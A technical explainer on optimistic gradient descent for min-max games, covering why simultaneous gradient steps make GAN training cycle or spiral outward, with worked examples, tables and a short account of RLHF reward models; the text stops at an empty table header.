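# Optimistic gradient descent for min-max games, and why training two networks against each other can cycle

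## Games between two learners, and the terms needed to follow them

Optimistic gradient descent is a method for training two models that have opposed objectives. Ordinary machine learning adjusts the parameters of one network to lower a single number, the loss, and when the loss falls and then levels off, that is a fair sign that training has finished. Other systems train two networks against each other. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network (the generator) produces images while a second (the discriminator) learns to tell them from real photographs, so an improvement for one is a setback for the other. With plain gradient steps, the parameters of the two networks can circle the solution or move away from it. The optimistic method changes one term of the step, and it converges in the simplest games of this kind.

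When two networks are trained against each other, their loss curves keep swinging and are little help in judging whether the pair is converging or when to stop. *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) found the curves largely uninformative, since each player can undo the other's progress. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) explains that each network's loss also depends on the other's parameters, so every update to one network changes the other's loss surface. If the generator's loss rises, the generator may have got worse or the discriminator may have got better.

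### The game, its solution and the plain step

A min-max game is a problem of the form

min over x, max over y of f(x, y)

in which one player chooses x to lower f and the other chooses y to raise it. For neural networks x and y are long lists of numbers, the weights of the two networks. Throughout, x minimises and y maximises. The solution is a saddle point, a pair (x*, y*) from which neither player can improve by moving alone:

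f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every x and every y.

A Nash equilibrium extends the same idea to any game, including general-sum games, where one player's gain need not equal the other's loss.

Saddle points are easiest to guarantee when f is convex in x (bowl-shaped, for each fixed y) and concave in y (dome-shaped, for each fixed x). John von Neumann proved in 1928 that on closed, bounded, convex sets such a game has the same value whichever player commits first. Outside this class, a solution may not exist. In his lecture *Min-Max Optimization I*, Daskalakis gives the example f(x, y) = −(x − y)², with x and y between 0 and 1. The player choosing y does best by matching x, the player choosing x does best by moving away from y, and no pair satisfies both. Games between deep networks are not convex-concave, so the usual target is a local Nash equilibrium, where the two inequalities hold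 only for small moves.

To get there, each player follows a gradient. The gradient ∇x f lists the slope of f along each coordinate of x, and ∇y f does the same for y. The step size η (eta) sets how far a player moves along it. With simultaneous updates, both players compute their gradients at the current pair and then move:

x(t+1) = x(t) − η ∇x f(x(t), y(t))

y(t+1) = y(t) + η ∇y f(x(t), y(t))

This is gradient descent-ascent, or GDA. Grosse (2022) combines the two update equations into one in the lecture slides *Differentiable Games*. Let z = (x, y), and let F(z) = (∇x f, −∇y f) be the joint vector of gradients with the sign of y's part reversed. A plain step is then z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t)). With alternating updates, x moves first, and y's gradient is evaluated at x's new position.

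The function f(x, y) = x² + xy − y² has its saddle point at (0, 0), and F = (2x + y, 2y − x). From (1, 1) with η = 0.1, a simultaneous step leads to (0.7, 0.9). An alternating step leads to (0.7, 0.87), because the update to y uses the new x. The difference is small after one step but matters over thousands, and practitioners have not agreed on which method to use. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, recommended simultaneous steps, one for each player, while Grosse's slides describe alternating steps as the typical practice.

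This example is also a monotone game, which means that (F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′) ≥ 0 for any two points z and z′. In the example the left side equals 2‖z − z′‖², so plain steps with a small enough η converge. All convex-concave min-max games are monotone, but many guarantee only that the left side is at least 0, and in those games plain steps can fail to converge.

### Measuring distance from the solution

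The example also shows why the loss is a poor gauge. At the saddle point f equals 0, but f is also (almost exactly) 0 at (0.618, 1), which is nowhere near it. A better gauge asks how much each player could still gain. Grnarova and colleagues use the duality gap, which at a pair (x, y) is

max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y).

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a saddle point. In the example it equals 1.25(x² + y²), so the simultaneous step above reduces it from 2.5 to 1.625.

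Nobody can compute the two extremes exactly for networks. Grnarova and colleagues instead copy each network, train the copy for a fixed number of steps against its frozen opponent, and measure the result on held-out data. In one run on handwritten digits, the generator was producing only a single digit. The gap had levelled off, as if training had finished, but it stayed above zero, so its level matters as well as its trend. Sidheekh and colleagues found that a copy does not move if it starts where its gradient is zero, so the estimate comes out near zero at bad resting points as well as good ones. They therefore add a little random noise to the copy's weights before training it. Even then, a copy with limited training falls short of the best reply, so the estimate is, if anything, too low. This makes a large gap good evidence that the pair has not settled, but a small gap weaker evidence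 that it has.

### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the game that made all this a practical concern. The generator G turns random noise into a sample. The discriminator D gives the probability that a sample is real. They play

min over G, max over D of E[log D(real)] + E[log(1 − D(G(noise)))]

where E stands for the average over samples. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. At the solution the generated samples have the same distribution as the real ones, and D can do no better than answer ½ everywhere.

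The paper proves convergence to that solution if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's update acts directly on the probability distribution of its samples. Real training meets neither condition. It adjusts the weights rather than the distribution itself, and the problem is not convex in the weights. It also stops well short of the best discriminator, because the procedure alternates k discriminator steps with one generator step, and the experiments used k = 1.

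Common practice also departs from the theory in the generator's loss. Early in training, the discriminator confidently identifies fakes, so log(1 − D) is nearly flat and the generator receives almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D(G(noise)) instead. This gives stronger gradients, but the players' losses no longer sum to zero. As Grosse points out, this means typical GANs are not zero-sum. They are general-sum games, so theorems about min-max games do not automatically apply to them.

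The Wasserstein GAN is a true min-max game, which is why theorists often test methods on it. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the logarithms with a plain difference. With θ for the generator's weights and w for the discriminator's, the objective is

inf over θ, sup over w of E[D_w(real)] − E[D_w(G_θ(noise))]

"Inf" and "sup" are versions of min and max that also cover cases where the extreme value may not be attained. D_w can now output any number instead of a probability, but it must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning its output may not change by more than its input does. The Wasserstein papers call this network a critic because it no longer classifies, as *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains. This report uses "discriminator" for both kinds of network.

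Under the Lipschitz condition, the best discriminator's score equals the earth-mover distance, which is the smallest total of mass times distance needed to move one distribution's probability mass onto the other. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two parallel lines a distance θ apart. The earth-mover distance between them is |θ|, which shrinks smoothly as the lines approach. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN amounts to minimising, stays at log 2 until the lines coincide and then drops to 0, so it has no slope to follow.

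To keep the discriminator roughly Lipschitz, "Wasserstein GAN" clips every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each step, which the paper calls "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". It also trains the discriminator for five steps per generator step, so that the discriminator's score is a usable estimate of the distance. In the paper's experiments on bedroom images, the loss was useful for monitoring training because it fell as the images improved, whereas the standard GAN's estimate stayed level or rose as its images improved. However, the scale of the loss depends on the discriminator, so losses can't be compared across architectures.

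*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) describes a very small Wasserstein GAN in which the generator adds a vector θ to its noise and the discriminator computes w·(sample). If the data have mean v and the noise has mean zero, the objective is w·(v − θ). Apart from the shift by v, this is a bilinear game, meaning one of the form f(x, y) = x·Ay for a fixed matrix A, which is linear in each player's variables. The game is convex-concave and its solution is obvious (θ = v, w = 0), but even here plain simultaneous gradient steps fail to reach it.

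Images were the first large case because the generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which gives the slight change to each output value that would make the output look more real. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word can't change slightly, so Goodfellow's tutorial listed text as an open problem for GANs. For images, *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes GANs as an initial enabler of text-to-image models and as the state of the art for a long time.

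GANs are now compared mainly with diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many steps, but adversarial losses remain in use. *GAS* (2025) uses one to improve the sampling of diffusion models. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, dispute that GANs are inherently hard to train. They changed the loss, added two penalties on the discriminator's gradient, and proved that training then converges if it starts close enough to the solution. The proof needs only one of the penalties, but in their test on stacked digit images, training with only the penalty on real data diverged early, while training with both succeeded. Because the proof applies only near the solution, it gives little indication of how training will behave at the start of a run.

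### The last iterate and the average iterate

After a run of T steps, either the last iterate or the average iterate can be taken as the answer. The last iterate is the final pair of parameters, and the average iterate is the mean of the parameters over all of training. If the parameters circle the solution, the last iterate never reaches it, but the average iterate can be close to it.

In convex-concave games, if the parameters stay in a bounded convex set and η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the average pair after T steps is provably an approximate equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain more than an amount of order 1/√T by deviating. Taking a hundred times as many steps therefore makes this bound ten times smaller. The guarantee does not cover the last iterate.

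The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, and Daskalakis and colleagues call averaging their weights "prohibitive". Two networks with the same hidden units in a different order compute the same function, but a network with the mean of their weights generally computes a different one. Averaging can still help when the weights stay in one region. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (*The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, 2018) compared a uniform average of the generator's weights with an exponential one, which keeps 99.99% of the old average at each step, so early weights gradually count for less. They scored the images by FID, a distance between the statistics of real and generated images, where lower is better.

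| Dataset | No averaging | Uniform average | Exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.84 | 16.59 | 12.56 |
| STL-10 | 22.33 | 26.11 | 19.64 |
| ImageNet | 24.59 | 26.77 | 21.83 |

The uniform average, which the theorem covers, made two of the three results worse, even though it started only after 100,000 steps. When it started from the first step on CIFAR-10, it failed outright. The exponential average helped on all three and adds almost no overhead, so it is a sensible default. But it has no comparable guarantee, and Yazıcı and colleagues showed that even for f(x, y) = xy it keeps circling, though in a much smaller orbit. Averaging happens outside the training loop, so it doesn't change how the two networks move.

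### Language models and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure for training language models, also uses two networks. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes the standard version in four stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. They then collect preference data by having the model write two answers to a prompt and asking a person to pick the better one. Next they train a reward model, a network r that scores answers, to predict those choices. Finally they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In this setting the language model is called the policy, π, a probability distribution over answers for each prompt.

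The reward model usually learns through the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change these percentages.

In the last stage the policy maximises

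E[r(answer)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model from the first stage, and β sets its weight. For a given r, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times the probability of the other. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, and any error in the reward model has a correspondingly larger effect.

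Usually, the reward model is trained first and then frozen. The policy is therefore optimized against a fixed objective, so the cycling of min-max games does not arise. Chi and colleagues also describe an online version, which gathers new comparisons of the current policy's answers and repeats both kinds of training in rounds. In that version the reward model does change in response to the policy, but it is still trained to predict human choices, so it is not necessarily the policy's opponent.

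## Why simultaneous gradient steps circle or spiral outward

The simplest game in which plain gradient steps fail is f(x, y) = xy, where x and y are single numbers. The first player chooses x to minimize the product, and the second chooses y to maximize it. The only saddle point is (0, 0), because if either player's number is nonzero, the other player can improve their own result without limit. The gradients are ∇x f = y and ∇y f = x, so each player's gradient depends only on the other player's position. At (5, 0), for example, the first player's gradient is zero even though x is far from its solution.

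### The circle in continuous time

As η shrinks towards zero, the steps merge into a smooth path along which x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The squared distance from the solution, x² + y², therefore changes at the rate

2x · (−y) + 2y · x = 0.

The distance stays constant, so the pair travels around a circle and never gets any closer to the centre.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) gives a simple example of this in a GAN. Every real sample is the number 0, the generator outputs a number θ, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a weight ψ, with a high score meaning "fake". When θ is positive, ψ rises, and the generator's gradient then moves θ down towards 0. ψ is at its largest when θ reaches 0, so θ continues past the correct answer and becomes negative. ψ then starts to fall, and θ eventually turns back and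 overshoots 0 from the other side.

In this example, θ² + ψ² stays constant for both the original logarithmic loss and an unclipped Wasserstein loss. Huang and colleagues proved that a newer loss, which scores each fake relative to a real sample, can also fail to converge in this way. With the alternative generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues suggested, log D(G(noise)), the continuous path does converge, but extremely slowly.

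### What a finite step adds

A simultaneous step takes x to x − ηy and y to y + ηx. When the new coordinates are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²), whatever the starting point. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains this geometrically. The gradient points along the tangent to a circle around the solution, so each step lands outside that circle.

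With η = 0.1, the factor is only about 1.005 per step, but it compounds. After 100 steps the distance is about 1.64 times its starting value, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times. One lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out than it began.

Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. With η = 0.01, a lap takes about 628 steps and ends about 3% further out. Shrinking the steps over time doesn't help either. If step t has size 1/t, the distance from the solution levels off at about 1.92 times its starting value while the pair keeps circling, more and more slowly. Late in such a run, the pair is further from the solution than when it started, even though the weights hardly move and seem to have converged.

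*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues, 2018) proved a general version of this for games on bounded sets. If a bilinear game has a saddle point away from the edge of the set, plain steps with exact gradients do not converge to it, even when the step size varies. In strictly convex-concave games, plain steps do converge if the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, even with noisy gradients.

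### Taking turns

In the xy game, letting y respond to x's new position changes one entry of the matrix that carries (x, y) to the next pair:

simultaneous: [1, −η; η, 1], with determinant 1 + η²

alternating: [1, −η; η, 1 − η²], with determinant 1

The determinant is the factor by which a step multiplies area. Simultaneous steps increase the area of any region of starting points, while alternating steps leave it unchanged. The table shows both methods starting from (1, 1) with η = 0.1.

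| Step | Simultaneous (x, y) | Distance | Alternating (x, y) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.414 | (1, 1) | 1.414 |
| 1 | (0.900, 1.100) | 1.421 | (0.900, 1.090) | 1.414 |
| 2 | (0.790, 1.190) | 1.428 | (0.791, 1.169) | 1.412 |
| 3 | (0.671, 1.269) | 1.435 | (0.674, 1.237) | 1.408 |
| 10 | (−0.312, 1.453) | 1.486 | (−0.261, 1.341) | 1.366 |
| 100 | (−0.560, −2.257) | 2.326 | (−0.316, −1.358) | 1.394 |

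Alternating steps leave the quantity x² + y² − ηxy unchanged. For η below 2, the points where it takes a fixed value form an ellipse, so the pair stays on that ellipse forever. A determinant of 1 does not guarantee this by itself, since a step could stretch in one direction and shrink in another. In the table, the quantity equals 1.9 at every alternating step, and the pair's distance from the origin swings between about 1.345 and 1.414.

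Bailey and colleagues proved the same for any bilinear game x·Ay. If the players use step sizes η₁ and η₂, the orbit is bounded when √(η₁η₂) is below 2/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. A pair that starts away from (0, 0) then also stays away from it. Bailey and colleagues state the condition with "at most" instead of "below", but their bound no longer limits the orbit at exactly 2/‖A‖. In the xy game with η = 2, alternating steps from (1, 0) lead to (1, 2), (−3, −4) and (5, 6), and the points keep moving farther from (0, 0).

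Alternating updates are an old method from physics called leapfrog. Physicists use it to simulate planetary orbits because it approximately conserves energy over very long runs. This property is undesirable in GAN training, which should lose energy and converge.

### Orbits, outward spirals and limit cycles

Papers on GANs often use "cycling" for three different behaviours.

| Behaviour | Distance from the solution | What sets its size | Where it occurs in the xy game |
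|---|---|---|---|
| True orbit | Stays between fixed limits | The starting point | Continuous time; alternating updates |
| Outward spiral | Grows without limit | The step size and the number of steps | Simultaneous updates |
| Limit cycle | Settles into a repeating loop | The bound on the weights | Simultaneous updates with clipped weights |

An orbit and a limit cycle can look much the same in a plot of the loss, but a second run from a different starting point can distinguish them. An orbit changes size, while a limit cycle caused by clipping stays the same size. Raising the clipping bound makes that limit cycle larger.

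Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* that the choice of update matters in the same way on real images. They trained a very small GAN on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The generator added a vector to random noise, and the discriminator had a single layer. With the same starting point and a step size of 0.2, simultaneous updates spiralled outward, alternating updates settled into a stable cycle, and extragradient, which takes a trial step before the real one, converged. The game used the logarithmic loss and random batches of ten samples, so these differences don't require a perfectly bilinear objective or exact gradients. However, the networks were far simpler than those in any practical GAN.

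### A generator that learns a mean

The small Wasserstein GAN of Daskalakis and colleagues shows how clipping hides a spiral. Its objective is w·(v − θ), and here the data come from a Gaussian distribution with mean v = (3, 4). Let u = θ − v be the generator's error. A plain simultaneous step is then

u(t+1) = u(t) + ηw(t)

w(t+1) = w(t) − ηu(t)

Apart from a change of sign, each coordinate plays its own copy of the xy game.

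The paper appears to give two different accounts of this game. Its figure shows plain descent settling into a limit cycle around (3, 4), and the text states that plain steps "always lead to a limit cycle irrespective of the step size". But Proposition 1 proves that plain descent on x·y diverges from any start where x and y are both nonzero. The proof is the calculation above, in which the squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + η² per step.

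The path in the figure cycles because Daskalakis and colleagues clipped the discriminator's weights at 10, while the proposition puts no bounds on the players. The pair at first spirals outward, as in the proposition. Once a weight reaches 10 or −10, clipping moves the pair inward by as much as the updates move it outward, and the path repeats. With η = 0.1, the update rule gives a cycle in which each coordinate of the generator's estimate swings about 11 units to either side of the true value. That width depends almost entirely on the clipping bound and not at all on the data.

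The average over the cycle still equals (3, 4) because deviations on opposite sides cancel, but the last iterate could be almost anywhere on the loop.

### Curvature against rotation

The xy game is an extreme case because neither player's objective has any curvature of its own. Adding some gives

f(x, y) = (μ/2)x² + bxy − (μ/2)y²

where μ measures the curvature that draws each player towards 0, and b measures how strongly the players' gradients depend on each other. A simultaneous step multiplies the distance from the solution by

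√((1 − ημ)² + η²b²).

This is below 1 only if

η < 2μ / (μ² + b²).

With μ = 0, as in the xy game, no step size gives convergence. The earlier example x² + xy − y² has μ = 2 and b = 1, so the steps converge for any η below 0.8. As b grows relative to μ, the limit on η falls quickly. The next table sets μ = 1 and uses the best step size, which is half the limit.

| b | Limit on η | Steps to cut the distance tenfold |
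|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.0198 | 463 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | about 46,000 |

The number of steps that simultaneous updates need grows roughly with the square of b/μ. Grosse points out that with alternating updates, it grows only in proportion to b/μ. With μ = 1 and b = 10, for instance, alternating updates can use η = 0.1, about five times the simultaneous limit, and need about 22 steps instead of 463. They still don't converge when the game is pure rotation, with no curvature (μ = 0).

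Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, extended the test to any smooth game near a solution. There the joint gradient F is approximately a matrix times the displacement from the solution. The matrix's eigenvalues are complex numbers, whose real parts correspond to μ and imaginary parts to b. The step size has to satisfy the limit for every eigenvalue, so one direction that is nearly all rotation can force the whole network to take small steps.

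They also measured the eigenvalues in a small GAN learning eight narrow clusters of points arranged in a circle. Each network had four hidden layers of 16 units. Near the solution, most eigenvalues had real parts very close to zero, so the motion there was almost pure rotation. Ordinary simultaneous training jumped between the clusters and had not settled after 20,000 steps. This shows that networks can behave much like the xy game, but not how closely a large GAN resembles it.

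The amount of curvature also depends on the data. Mescheder and colleagues (2018) cite a proof by Nagarajan and Kolter that ordinary GAN training converges near a solution, for small enough steps, when the data and the generator's samples spread smoothly over the whole space. Natural images probably don't spread this way, since most combinations of pixel values are not images. Spreading the samples out with random noise can restore convergence, but the proof for Mescheder and colleagues' one-number GAN requires a curved loss, and the Wasserstein loss isn't curved. This is consistent with the Gaussian-mean example, where plain steps fail even though the data are perfectly smooth.

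### Adding curvature with a penalty

If rotation dominates because there is too little curvature, one remedy is to add some. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Grimmer and colleagues did this by adding a penalty of (α/2) times the squared size of each network's weights. Simultaneous updates diverged with α = 0 and settled into a limit cycle with α = 0.2 and 0.4. The cycle shrank to a point somewhere between α = 0.4 and 0.6. So a limit cycle can also appear without clipping, and its width then depends on the penalty.

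Penalising both networks has the drawback of moving the solution. In the Gaussian-mean game, adding (α/2)‖θ‖² − (α/2)‖w‖² changes the generator's solution from v to v/(1 + α²). With α = 0.5, the pair would converge to (2.4, 3.2) instead of (3, 4). This shift doesn't show in Grimmer and colleagues' example because the solution there is already close to zero.

A penalty on the discriminator alone avoids the problem, because the penalty is zero at the discriminator's correct weight, w = 0. If −(γ/2)y² is added to the xy game, with γ at most 2, simultaneous steps converge whenever η is below γ. The equivalent in a larger GAN is a zero-centred gradient penalty, which penalizes any slope in the discriminator's output around the samples. Mescheder and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on the networks, both simultaneous and alternating updates with such a penalty converge if they start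 close enough to the solution.

The experiments support the penalty more strongly on images than on small problems. On four two-dimensional datasets, with each method at its best settings, penalised training ended only slightly closer to the true distribution than unpenalised training. On ImageNet and on large images of faces, unpenalised training quickly collapsed to a narrow range of outputs, while training with the penalty stayed stable.

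### Fixes that narrow the cycle

Daskalakis and colleagues tried three common changes to plain descent in the Gaussian-mean game: momentum, a gradient penalty, and several discriminator steps per generator step. They report that the changes narrowed the cycle but never removed it, and that extra discriminator steps helped most. Even a run that combined all three, with 15 discriminator steps per generator step, still cycled.

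Their gradient penalty came from *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* and is centred on one instead of zero. In this game it equals λ(‖w‖ − 1)², so it shrinks the discriminator's weights when their length is above 1 but pushes them away from the solution, w = 0, when it is below 1. Huang and colleagues give the same reason for the failure of one-centred penalties in general: these penalties push the discriminator to keep a slope even after the generator is perfect, and that slope moves the generator away again.

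Extra discriminator steps would end the cycling if they brought the discriminator to its optimum every time, because the generator would then face an ordinary minimisation problem. A fixed number of steps does not get that far. In the xy game, k discriminator steps in a row equal one step k times as long, and with alternating updates the determinant is still 1. The extra steps flatten the orbit, so that the generator swings only about 1/√k as far as the discriminator. With 15 steps this ratio is about a quarter, which explains why the cycle looked so much narrower. The extra steps also lower the limit on the step size, from 2 to about 0.89 with five discriminator steps.

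The evidence that momentum helps is weaker. Momentum adds a multiple β of the previous move to the next one, and in ordinary training β is usually positive. In the xy game with simultaneous updates and η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step without momentum and by about 4.6% per step in the long run with β = 0.5. With β = −0.5, the growth slows to about 0.07% per step, but the path still leads outward. In their main text, Daskalakis and colleagues credit all three changes with narrowing the cycle, but in their appendix they say only that some of the changes did. The growth rates above suggest that positive momentum was not one of them.

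Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues proved in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2019) that simultaneous updates diverge on bilinear games whether momentum is positive, zero or negative. Of the combinations they studied, only alternating updates with negative momentum converge. They also found that GAN papers had been using smaller and smaller momentum values, so practitioners seem to have moved in the right direction by trial and error. Huang and colleagues used no momentum because the best negative value would have been another difficult setting to tune.

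The optimistic update also converges in the xy game, and it does so with simultaneous steps and without a penalty.

### Good averages from players that never settle

Online learning, the study of players who choose repeatedly and adjust to the results, also offers an explanation for cycling. The field usually measures performance by regret, which is how much more the best single fixed choice would have earned than the player did over the same period. A player has no regret if their average regret over time falls to zero or below. When both players in a min-max game with payoffs like x·Ay have no regret, their average choices approach an equilibrium.

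The circle in the xy game meets this standard. Over a full lap, y averages zero, so any fixed x would have earned the first player an average of zero. The player's actual average is also zero, because xy is positive for half of the lap and negative by the same amount for the other half. Neither player would have done better with a fixed choice, even though the pair is no closer to (0, 0) than it was at the start.

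In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that this cycling happens for a family of learning methods called follow the regularized leader. Each player picks the choice that maximizes total payoff so far minus a penalty for extreme choices. The family includes gradient descent and multiplicative weights, a standard method for adjusting probabilities. In continuous time, each player's average regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t. This bound shrinks faster than the best general guarantee for separate steps. Even so, from almost every starting point, the players' current choices return infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where they started.

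In the game Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. At the equilibrium, both show heads half of the time. As the players adjust their probabilities of showing heads, the long-run averages approach one half, but the current probabilities keep circling around it.

The proof resembles the argument for alternating updates. A cloud of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, so it can't shrink to a single point, and a conserved quantity keeps the players from drifting away permanently. The result assumes continuous time and an equilibrium in which both players use all of their options. Without such an equilibrium, the players drop some options and then circle among the rest, and they can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which nobody randomises. With discrete steps, the behaviour is often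 worse. *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) notes that under multiplicative weights the averages still converge while the actual path cycles out towards the edge of the allowed region.

Alternating updates recover the continuous-time guarantee with steps of ordinary size, as Bailey and colleagues showed. In the xy game the reason takes one line of algebra. Since x(t+1) = x(t) − ηy(t),

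x(t+1)² − x(t)² = −η (x(t+1) + x(t)) y(t).

The right side is η times the sum of the first player's payoffs against y(t) before and after its own move. When these payoffs are added up over a run, everything cancels except the first and last values of x. The player's total regret against a fixed choice a is therefore at most (x(0) − a)²/η, however long the game lasts and whatever the opponent does.

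In the run that starts at (1, 1) with η = 0.1, the first player's total regret against the correct choice, x = 0, cannot exceed 10. After a million steps, the average regret per step is at most 0.00001, yet the pair has never come closer to the solution than about 1.345.

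## How the optimistic update works

The optimistic update adds one term to plain gradient descent-ascent. With z = (x, y) and the joint gradient F, the rule is

z(t+1) = z(t) − 2ηF(z(t)) + ηF(z(t−1)).

Each player moves along twice its current gradient, minus its previous one. The same rule can be written as a plain step plus a correction:

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t)) − η(F(z(t)) − F(z(t−1))).

The correction depends on how much the gradient has changed since the last step. If the gradient stays the same, the correction is zero and the update is plain gradient descent. When the players' parameters cycle, the gradient keeps changing direction, so the correction continues to affect the updates.

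Each step computes one new gradient per player, as in plain gradient descent, and reuses that player's previous gradient from memory. Storing the previous gradients takes as much memory as the weights of the two networks. In *Optimistic Gradient Descent in a Bilinear Min-Max Problem*, a tutorial for Optax, a library of training methods, the optimiser stores them between steps. If the gradients come from random batches of data, the error in each one enters the update with weight 2η, and the next step cancels half of it.

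The first step has no previous gradient to use. Substituting the current gradient makes it an ordinary gradient step. Daskalakis and colleagues instead assumed an earlier position at twice the starting point, so in a bilinear game the first step doesn't change the position. Both choices work because their effect fades over later steps.

*The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) treats the optimistic update as a system whose state includes the current and previous positions. The system stops moving only when the two positions are equal and the gradient there is zero. Plain gradient descent stops at the same points, so the optimistic correction does not shift the solution, whereas a penalty on both players' weights can.

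### A guess about the next gradient

One derivation of the rule starts from follow the regularized leader, the family of online learning methods that includes gradient descent. Let g(s) be the gradient that the first player receives at step s. With a penalty on squared length, the player's next choice is the x that minimises

η x·(g(1) + … + g(t)) + ½‖x‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives x(t+1) = −η(g(1) + … + g(t)). Subtracting the same formula for x(t) leaves x(t+1) = x(t) − ηg(t), which is plain gradient descent.

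Rakhlin and Sridharan (2012), in *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences*, added a guess M(t+1) of the gradient that has not arrived yet:

x(t+1) = −η(g(1) + … + g(t) + M(t+1)).

The same subtraction now gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − η(g(t) + M(t+1) − M(t)).

Each update adds the new guess, M(t+1), and removes the old one, M(t), because the real gradient g(t) has replaced it. If the guess is always the last gradient received, then M(t+1) = g(t) and M(t) = g(t−1), which gives the optimistic update. Daskalakis and colleagues present this derivation for GANs without the ½ in the penalty, so their version, taken literally, gives steps of η/2 instead of η.

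The name "optimistic" comes from using the guess as if it were correct. Rakhlin and Sridharan proved that a player's total regret after T steps is then at most

R²/η + (η/2) × the sum over t of ‖g(t) − M(t)‖²,

where R² is the range of the penalty over the allowed choices. Only the error in the guess adds to regret over time. With perfect guesses, the regret stays below a constant however long the game lasts. With useless guesses, the bound is at most about twice the usual one. The last gradient is only one option. Rakhlin and Sridharan also consider an average of all past gradients, an average that gives older gradients less weight, and, for seasonal data, the value from one season earlier.

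Using the last gradient as a guess for the next one assumes that the opponent changes slowly, which is reasonable when the opponent also takes small gradient steps. In the game f(x, y) = xy, the first player's gradient is y, which changes by about ηx per step. If η = 0.1 and both players are equally far from zero, the guess is off by about 10%. If the second player takes five steps for each step of the first, the error rises to about 50%. This is why Daskalakis and colleagues expect optimism to help most when the generator and discriminator take one step each.

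*Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013) proved that two players using a version of the method in a finite min-max matrix game approach equilibrium at a rate of (log T)/T. This is faster than the 1/√T guarantee for plain steps, but both guarantees cover only the average iterate. For the xy game, a short calculation shows how the last iterate behaves.

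### Solving the xy game by hand

For f(x, y) = xy, the optimistic updates are

x(t+1) = x(t) − 2ηy(t) + ηy(t−1)

y(t+1) = y(t) + 2ηx(t) − ηx(t−1).

The algebra is easier if x and y form a single complex number, w = x + iy. Its size |w| is the distance from the solution, and multiplying it by i turns it a quarter of the way around the circle. A plain step multiplies w by 1 + iη, whose squared size is the familiar 1 + η². The optimistic step becomes

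w(t+1) = (1 + 2iη)w(t) − iηw(t−1).

To find paths that grow or shrink by a fixed factor λ at each step, substitute w(t) = λ^t. This gives

λ² − (1 + 2iη)λ + iη = 0.

In the quadratic formula, the expression under the square root is (1 + 2iη)² − 4iη. The imaginary parts cancel, leaving 1 − 4η², so the two solutions are

λ = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4η²)) + iη.

For η up to ½ the square root is real, and the squared sizes simplify to

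|λ|² = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4η²)).

Both factors have size below 1. Every path is a combination of the two solutions (except at η = ½, where they coincide), so every path converges to (0, 0). With η = 0.1, the smaller factor has size 0.1005, so its part of the path almost disappears within a few steps. The larger factor has squared size 0.9899, so the distance to (0, 0) then shrinks by about 0.5% per step. Plain steps increase that distance by almost the same percentage.

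The next table starts from (1, 1) with η = 0.1 and makes the first step a plain one.

| Step | Optimistic (x, y) | Distance | Distance with plain steps |
|---|---|---|---|
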